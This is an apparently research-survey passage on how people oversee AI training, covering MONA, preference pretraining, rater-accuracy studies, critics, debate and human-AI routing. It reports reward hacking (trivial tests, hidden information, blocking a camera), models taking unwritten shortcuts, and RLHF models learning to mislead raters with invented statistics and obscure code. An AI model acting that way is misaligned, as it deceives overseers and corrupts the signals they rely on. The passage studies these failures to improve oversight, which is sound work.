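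*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more broadly that a policy can exploit learned step markers just as it can exploit a reward model for whole answers. Human marks do not solve this, because they too usually reach the policy through a learned model. Marking written reasoning also creates a risk that a model will take shortcuts without writing about them. Google saw this in a training run it described in October 2026, after it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

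By 2026, the case for human step labels was weak in mathematics and programming, where checkers exist and models grade steps well. It was stronger for work whose quality only an expert can recognise. OpenAI's 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours at half a minute each, which a large developer could easily pay for. A step in a legal argument or a biology experiment would take longer to label, and few people would be able to judge it.

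### Approving a step without rewarding what follows

Even when each step is scored, reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. This is how a system learns to plan, but it can also learn to use early steps to prepare to cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, 2025) to remove that incentive.

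Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes up the total

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Under MONA, training at each step t pushes up only

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer looks ahead and approves actions that seem likely to lead somewhere good. The policy gets no credit for what actually happens later.

In one of the test environments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which succeeds if it passes the tests. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training then gives an average reward of 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depends only on the overseer's approval, say 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. The model still learns to write programs that pass its tests, but training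 no longer favors trivial ones.

The other environments were a loan application task, in which a model could hide information in its first step to influence a later decision, and a simple grid, in which an agent could block a camera and then collect rewards it had not earned. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these multi-step tricks. MONA avoided them without requiring the overseer to detect them, which is an advantage over asking people to catch reward hacking after the fact. But the tasks were small, the researchers knew in advance what the trick would be, and models or programs stood in for the human overseer.

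Under MONA, the policy cannot learn a good plan from its results unless the overseer recognises each step as promising. An overseer would have given AlphaGo's famous move little approval, and the later victory would not have counted in the move's favour. TAMER agents, which also learned only from the trainer's next rating, had a similar limitation in Tetris. How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. The loss would be small in routine office work and large in research, where even experts often can't tell which step will lead to a result. MONA also does nothing to prevent a trick that fits within a single step.

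MONA needs a person, or a model that predicts that person's judgement, to judge in advance whether an action is sensible, which a program checking final results cannot do. This makes the method safer where human judgement is good, but it also means that the competence limit restricts performance as well.

### Putting preferences into pretraining

RLHF begins after a model has learned to imitate trillions of words, including insults, errors and private information. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues asked whether it would be better never to teach the model to produce such text.

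In their most successful method, a scorer rates each segment of text before training, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, so it learns both kinds of text and which marker goes with each. In use, the developer starts every answer with the "good" marker. The model can still recognize insults, which it might not if all the bad text had been deleted, but it has learned that insults do not follow that marker.

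In small models, this reduced unwanted text up to tenfold and mostly preserved their other abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. This suggests that feedback works better when introduced earlier, at least for faults that show up in short passages of text.

Despite its title, the paper used programs rather than people to score the training text. A classifier scored it for offensive language, another program looked for personal details, and a third checked whether computer code followed a standard style. People had labelled examples for the classifier and written the style rules, but no one could have read all of the training text.

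Later work has relied less on people to label data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a safety classifier on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, then used it to filter web text. They also had models rewrite harmful passages in a safer context and marked the harmful text that remained. The share of attacks that got harmful answers from their model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well to the training data. Their models' rate of misaligned choices on test questions fell from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after later fine-tuning.

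These gains depend on scoring or writing an enormous amount of text, and people can handle only a tiny sample of it. People decide what counts as harmful and can check that sample, but they have to make these decisions before the model exists. Pretraining is therefore badly suited to correcting faults that nobody has thought of yet, which feedback on the model's own answers can still reveal.

### Adjusting a training run by hand

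A person can also intervene in training without judging any text. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) introduces a control panel that lets someone watch a run and change it without stopping it, for instance by returning to an earlier version of the model or altering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. Engineers already do some of this by restarting runs manually, as Meta did at least 35 times when training its OPT language model.

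In one demonstration, an expert fine-tuned GPT-2 and lowered the learning rate when the error began to swing up and down. The resulting model predicted unseen text better than one trained on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule is a weak baseline, since an automatic method might also have beaten it. In another demonstration, the researchers deliberately set the learning rate far too high, and a language model that read the training logs lowered it in time to save the run. This kind of control requires a person or model that can read a graph. It makes the model being trained better at whatever the training signal already rewards, so it cannot correct a signal that rewards the wrong thing.

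The panel can also add new human examples during a training run. The researchers used it with NeuralOS, a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image. After NeuralOS had trained for two months on scripted mouse and keyboard input, they put it online, collected 746 recordings of people using it over 14 days, and added them while training continued. The model got visibly better at things users often did, such as opening the Firefox browser and creating folders, which the scripts had evidently not taught it well enough.

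## Studies of how well unaided people judge model outputs

More recent comparisons and more detailed ratings improve a training signal only if the raters judge well. Researchers run experiments on raters to find out whether they do.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and newer figures for ordinary chat answers are similar. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Two researchers who judged 200 pairs for *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) agreed on 78%. Agreement looks lower in larger panels when every rater must give the same label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters did so for about a quarter of the responses.

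People tend to agree more when the question is narrow. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts applied tightly defined labels to the work of AI research agents and agreed 92.6% of the time.

Disagreement also clusters on particular items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) looked at texts that three people had each classified. When two of them disagreed about a text, language models matched the third person much less often and disagreed more with one another, probably because the text or the instructions were ambiguous. Asking more people about such a text gives a better estimate of how opinion divides but doesn't produce a right answer.

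### Confidence, length and layout

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what influences the overall score raters give an answer. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, including news summaries and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Needless refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers agreed most about refusals and least about factual errors, which take more effort to check.

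The researchers mixed in some answers to a different question. These were off topic but no more likely to be false than the others, yet the crowdworkers marked more of them as factually wrong. A bad first impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported more. This is good evidence that tone affects how people judge facts, though the researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked.

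Across all the texts, assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this correlation was bias, since better answers may also sound more confident.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate style from quality by having a model rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. The rewritten answer was longer, used a list, contained more jargon, flattered the user or was vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

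People did better than the models meant to stand in for them. On average, people's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12), while a reward model's scores correlated positively (+0.36). People chose the flattering answer about half the time, compared with about 75% to 85% for commercial models acting as judges. The exception was lists, which people mostly favored, as the reward models did.

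The reward models had nevertheless learned from preference data in which such features were slightly more common in the answers people preferred. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, for example, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Good answers may contain more technical terms, but a reward model cannot easily separate a preference for the terms from a preference for the content. A reward model can therefore acquire a bias that its raters don't have, and better raters alone would not prevent this.

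Other results on layout are mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred answers with headings and similar formatting in 57% of 60 verdicts, a sample too small to distinguish this from no preference. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports that participants found an AI and a human annotator about equally accurate sentence by sentence. But overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations and 23.4% the human's, perhaps because the AI's were better organised.

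Developers can instruct raters to resist some of this. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, annotators should favour the shorter answer when two seem tied. This rule helps only if the rater has noticed that the extra length adds nothing.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

These experiments on style measure how people judge a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning changes the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured raters' accuracy before and after training a model on a reward designed to resemble human judgement. The study took 150 hours of human work and used two kinds of task.

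In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained two versions of the model, one using a reward model trained on human verdicts on this type of task and the other using a reward model trained on general chat preferences.

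In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers counted a program as actually correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

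The raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, none of them saw the same question twice, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows approval, the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted. The researchers calculated this last share using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

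| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose in every case, but the outputs' correctness barely changed. The paper's summary reports that the share of wrong outputs raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions and 18.3 for programming. In relative terms, they accepted 50% to 60% more of the wrong outputs than before. With the task-specific reward model, their verdicts became less accurate than random guessing.

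The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. In one argument about academic publishing, the model made up statistics on the economic benefits of free access, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to believe it. The earlier model also made up evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments supported the other answer.

Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

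Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Reduced effort did not explain it either. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers instead rewarded a model for true correctness, its correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

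The study did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so it can't show how much either contributed. Time probably mattered a lot for the questions. A passage of that length takes around 15 minutes to read, and raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before reinforcement learning. Groups of people who read the same passages without a time limit had supplied the dataset's correct answers, so readers with enough time could evidently find them. In programming, raters used more than nine of their ten minutes, so extra time might have helped there too, but they would also have needed the skill to think of the unusual inputs on which a program fails.

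A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the question-answering result. They inspected the code and found that the model received only the opening of each passage during training, which they estimate was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not check answers and could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they repeated the training under these conditions, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

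Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They also argued that developers with less computing power commonly truncate long inputs.

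The reply is a better defence of the reward model than of the model it trained. People often have to judge work without reading everything behind it, but a model that cannot see the evidence can only learn to win approval by being persuasive. A capable system could usually win approval by being right or by being persuasive. The question-answering experiment therefore shows that people can be easy to mislead, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that misleads them.

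The programming result holds up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were so long that their endings were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The result depends on ten raters, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), so the study needs repeating with more people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which RLHF raised evaluators' ratings and made misleading language more common. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

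### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choice of answer. The experiment adapts a well-known psychological study of choice blindness, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph, and usually went on to explain why they had chosen it.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected.

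One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this answer for "specific and accurate information".

That participant's reaction was not the most common one. In 21% of swaps, the explanation drew on the substituted answer. In 34.5%, it matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so the person still had some memory of it. In 35.5%, it was too vague to match either answer. Language models did most of this sorting, and a person checked it.

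The swap came after the person had chosen, when an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded the real choice, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for training data. The experiment is stronger evidence that people's reasons are unstable than that their recorded labels are wrong. The result matters most to developers who collect written explanations or ask raters to confirm earlier decisions. The page also showed only one answer, whereas many professional labelling tools show both.

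Asking the same person twice is a more direct test of whether the labels are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a stable preference in every pair, 68% agreement means they choose the answer they prefer about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

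Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by using a program to flip some of the labels in a large set of human comparisons. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. For a small model, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger model, it halved at 33%.

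The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy hardly changes. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. If 20% of labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of the recorded comparisons, or 68%. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls from log(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39, to log(0.68/0.32), which is 0.75. The model still ranks A first, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss that the incentive to write A has nearly halved.

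If the loss is this even, the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty on drift to match. Uneven errors are more dangerous. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the signal almost disappeared. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did far less damage. People are also least consistent on close pairs, but inconsistent judgments of those pairs do much less harm than getting every one wrong.

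Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the training labels were flipped, this worked no better than picking at random, but the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew. A rising score is not evidence that the labels were good, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32.

### Specialists grading specialist work

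Developers can hire better judges than crowdworkers and students. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals grade work from 44 occupations. The tasks took an experienced person seven hours on average. Graders compared pieces of work from their own occupation without being told which came from a model, although writing style may have revealed the source of some.

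Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. They judged the best model's work at least as good as a human professional's in 47.6% of cases, so they were often assessing work of their own standard. Despite their expertise and the extra time, they agreed no more often than InstructGPT's contractors had on much simpler answers. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because two good accountants can want different things from a report.

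Experts find it easier to recognise work that falls well short of their standards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scored new evaluations designed by AI models and considered none of them useful.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. A model wrote memos, contract clauses and other documents for 30 realistic tasks, with instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate in quality. The lawyers spent 242 hours on the documents. For some tasks they compared two versions, and for others they scored each version against an expert-written checklist. They had up to 20 minutes for each judgement.

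In comparisons, the lawyers chose the version from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. With checklists, they scored that version higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), even though checklists took a median of 4.7 minutes and comparisons took 1.9. The lawyers gave both versions the same mark on about three-quarters of the checklist items. So narrow questions may make raters more consistent and still miss what separates good work from mediocre. These percentages somewhat understate the lawyers' ability, because an instruction to write excellent work does not always produce it.

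The lawyers also tended to prefer longer versions. Better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had the weaker version rewritten to be longer than the better one and repeated 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If so, the lawyers chose the better version slightly less than half the time when it was shorter. Thoroughness is valuable in legal work, so some of this preference may be sound judgement. But training a model on these preferences would strongly reward longer outputs.

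### What more raters, time or expertise can fix

Adding raters removes errors that people make independently. In the legal study, lawyers gave about 17 verdicts per task on each pair of quality levels. If one lawyer picks the better version 66.9% of the time and the lawyers' errors are independent, a majority of 17 will pick it more than 90% of the time. The pooled comparisons recovered the intended quality order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

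Pooling judgments makes a shared bias worse. The length estimate implies that a single lawyer picks the better version about 45% of the time when it is the shorter one, so a majority vote of 17 lawyers would pick it only about a third of the time.

More time helps when the evidence is in front of the rater and the rater uses the time. Wen's study is the clearest case, because raters could find the answers by reading the passages to the end. But people don't always use the time they have. The lawyers had 20 minutes to compare documents and typically took two. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked AI-suggested labels. When they also had to correct each label they rejected, they reported fewer errors and missed more. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The extra work of writing corrections discourages people from finding faults, which is a problem for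 methods that rely on those corrections.

Greater expertise helps when specialists know something that other raters don't. A large developer could afford specialists for a few important fields, but probably not for every kind of work a general-purpose model does. The most efficient method in the experiments on online feedback needed about 20,000 comparisons, though with a simulated rater. If each comparison took an hour, as in *GDPval*, that would be 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. At $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates the legal study used for its lawyers' time, it would cost $2.5 million. If 64 experts worked in parallel on each round, the judging would take about 13 days around the clock.

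Expertise cannot remove a bias that the experts share, and it doesn't help when the work is beyond every expert. The legal and occupational studies didn't test work that hard, because their graders judged work that people in their profession do every day. Researchers can study the problem only indirectly, by giving people work that is too hard for them but that someone else can mark.

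## Experiments that give human judges AI help

Researchers often test whether AI help makes people better judges by using a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who can't do the task reliably, and experts, who can. The non-experts use the model to reach answers they trust, without expert advice, and the experts mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both medical research and a lot of misinformation, and doctors would then check the advice. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system that outperforms all experts.

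### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with their exam questions and timed story questions. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
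| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For the exam questions, they often asked about each answer option in a new conversation to spot inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotes they could look up.

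The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a system that outperforms all experts. This feedback probably made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. On each task, the researchers also excluded one of the five participants, who had done better alone than the model. The design requires people who do worse than the model, but the exclusion could hide cases in which help makes a good judge worse.

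The model made people too confident, which is a bigger problem for training. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without help to 80% with it. Even when the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its labels were right only 81% of the time.

### From a critique to a verdict

In a chat, the person has to know what to ask, whereas with critique assistance a model points out possible flaws and the person decides which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. A user wanted a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with the name of that folder.

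Suppose a program should open only files in the folder /safedir. It opens /safedir/notes.txt and refuses /home/notes.txt, so it looks correct to a rater who tries both. According to a critique from CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model, someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder. The rater can test this with /safedir_old/passwords.txt. The program wrongly opens that file because its path also starts with "/safedir", so the rater can mark the program as unsafe. Without the critique, the rater would have had to think of that input unaided. If the critique had been wrong, the same test would have shown that too.

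Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Labellers shown eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. To check that people were not just accepting bad critiques, the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so they still missed it more than half the time. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% without, so help did not make labellers noticeably less accurate.

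The models also seemed to detect flaws they did not describe. They were better at telling whether a summary was flawed than at writing a critique explaining why, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This limits how much critiques can help, because a person can only check a flaw that the model describes.

Human competence also limits the training of a good critic, since someone has to judge the critiques. McAleese and colleagues got around this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The same contractors then ranked critiques of that code. They could tell whether a critique had found the bug because they had put it there, even if they could not have found it themselves.

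CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

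People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, but they reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which matters for training because a false alarm can lower the reward for correct code.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search step that normally refines its critiques, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors seriously lowered the rating of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because CriticGPT had selected the answers for review and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, it suggests that the original training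 data contained many errors that a critic could help people catch.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved labels, so the study does not show how much better the resulting policy would be. They warn that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent biases of its own, which reinforcement learning could then amplify.

### How a debate works

Some critiques are too hard for a person to check, and the critic may be wrong or dishonest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which a second model has an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes.

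Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to one million. The correct answer is 78,498, but one debater claims 78,499. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check a million of them. The debate could go as follows:

1. The opponent disputes the total.
2. The first debater has to say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong.
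3. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first debater has to split that half in the same way.
4. After 20 splits, only one number is left. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime, and the judge checks.

The debate has reduced a false claim about a million numbers to a false claim about a single number. The theoretical case for debate generalises this idea. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, which take a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. A judge who only has to check a proposed solution can handle the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP.

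*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of points a judge has to check in a debate need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. In theory, debate could therefore ease both the coverage limit and the competence limit. But the proofs assume perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. Few real disagreements divide into smaller questions as neatly as a count of primes does, and an argument about a company's strategy may never reach a point that a judge can check directly.

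### Debates in front of human judges

Debate did not help human judges in the first tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, judges did about as well without any arguments.

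Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by having the two sides respond to each other for as long as the judge wanted. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that they took turns. They could quote short passages from the story, and the software marked these quotes as genuine. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to continue.

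The researchers gave each judge a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who reached 80% after two extra rounds would score −0.42, and one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1.

In the baseline, which researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. This baseline is harsh, because an ordinary assistant is not assigned to mislead people that often, but it shows what happens when a persuasive model has no opponent.

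In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which language models argued both sides. For each turn, a model wrote 16 arguments and the system used the one it rated most persuasive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions, instead of fiction. The table shows how often human judges were right.

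| Experiment | Who argued | Without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | GPT-4 | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | AI models | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser in three of the four comparisons. In the exception, GPT-4 rarely misled judges. They were right 87% of the time when it was the only adviser and argued for the wrong answer, so they had little need for an opponent to point out its errors. Skilled human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Debate may therefore become more useful as models get better at deception, provided that they also get better at exposing it.

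Human debate was also the only condition in which the average judge scored better on Michael and colleagues' measure than they would have by answering 50–50 at the start. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript. This would make debate easier to use in training, since the models could finish arguing before a person gets involved. Judges' high confidence was also a better sign that they were right than it had been in Bowman and colleagues' chats. When the researchers kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them. A developer could train on those verdicts and discard the rest, though the discarded questions would probably be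 the hardest.

The task suited debate well because the stories were hidden from the judges, who lacked information more than ability, and a short, verified quote could supply that information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Many difficult questions in science or engineering have no passage that settles them, and a model may have learned things in training that it cannot cite. An opponent can still point out a gap in a long proof, but the judge has to understand the proof well enough to see the gap.

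The COVID-19 result is encouraging because the judges already had beliefs about the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate made people more accurate despite their prior beliefs, and that it corrected far more false beliefs than it overturned true ones. A single adviser made them more confident but no more accurate. These experiments measured people's verdicts but did not train a model on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training because it tests whether debate produces better reward labels, but its judges are weaker models rather than people.

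### Sending each case to a person or a model

When an AI judge is already more accurate than people, a person's verdict may not be useful even with AI help. Developers can instead ask people only about the cases that are hardest for the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences, each either accurate or inaccurate, from answers by Google's Gemini models.

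The researchers' AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with that verdict. If 30 of 50 judgements were "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence. They sent people the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less and kept the AI's verdict on the others.

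| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 using AI-selected evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about. The gain from sending those sentences to people is

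share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

or 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), which is about 1.6 percentage points. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

The researchers compared nine types of AI help on the uncertain sentences, and only one made individual raters significantly more accurate. It showed them the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters improved from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no worse on the others. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse where it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes from two studies that it is hard to help people who can see the output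 of a system they know is usually right.

One of the nine types was a simple debate, with one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". It neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored it. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides and the two arguments gave people a lot to read.

In a later round, showing people evidence no longer helped. The raters had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83% (counting each rater separately). Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since many of the people who received evidence in that test could have taken part before. Sending uncertain cases to people still worked, reaching 90.3%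 accuracy when they had no assistance.

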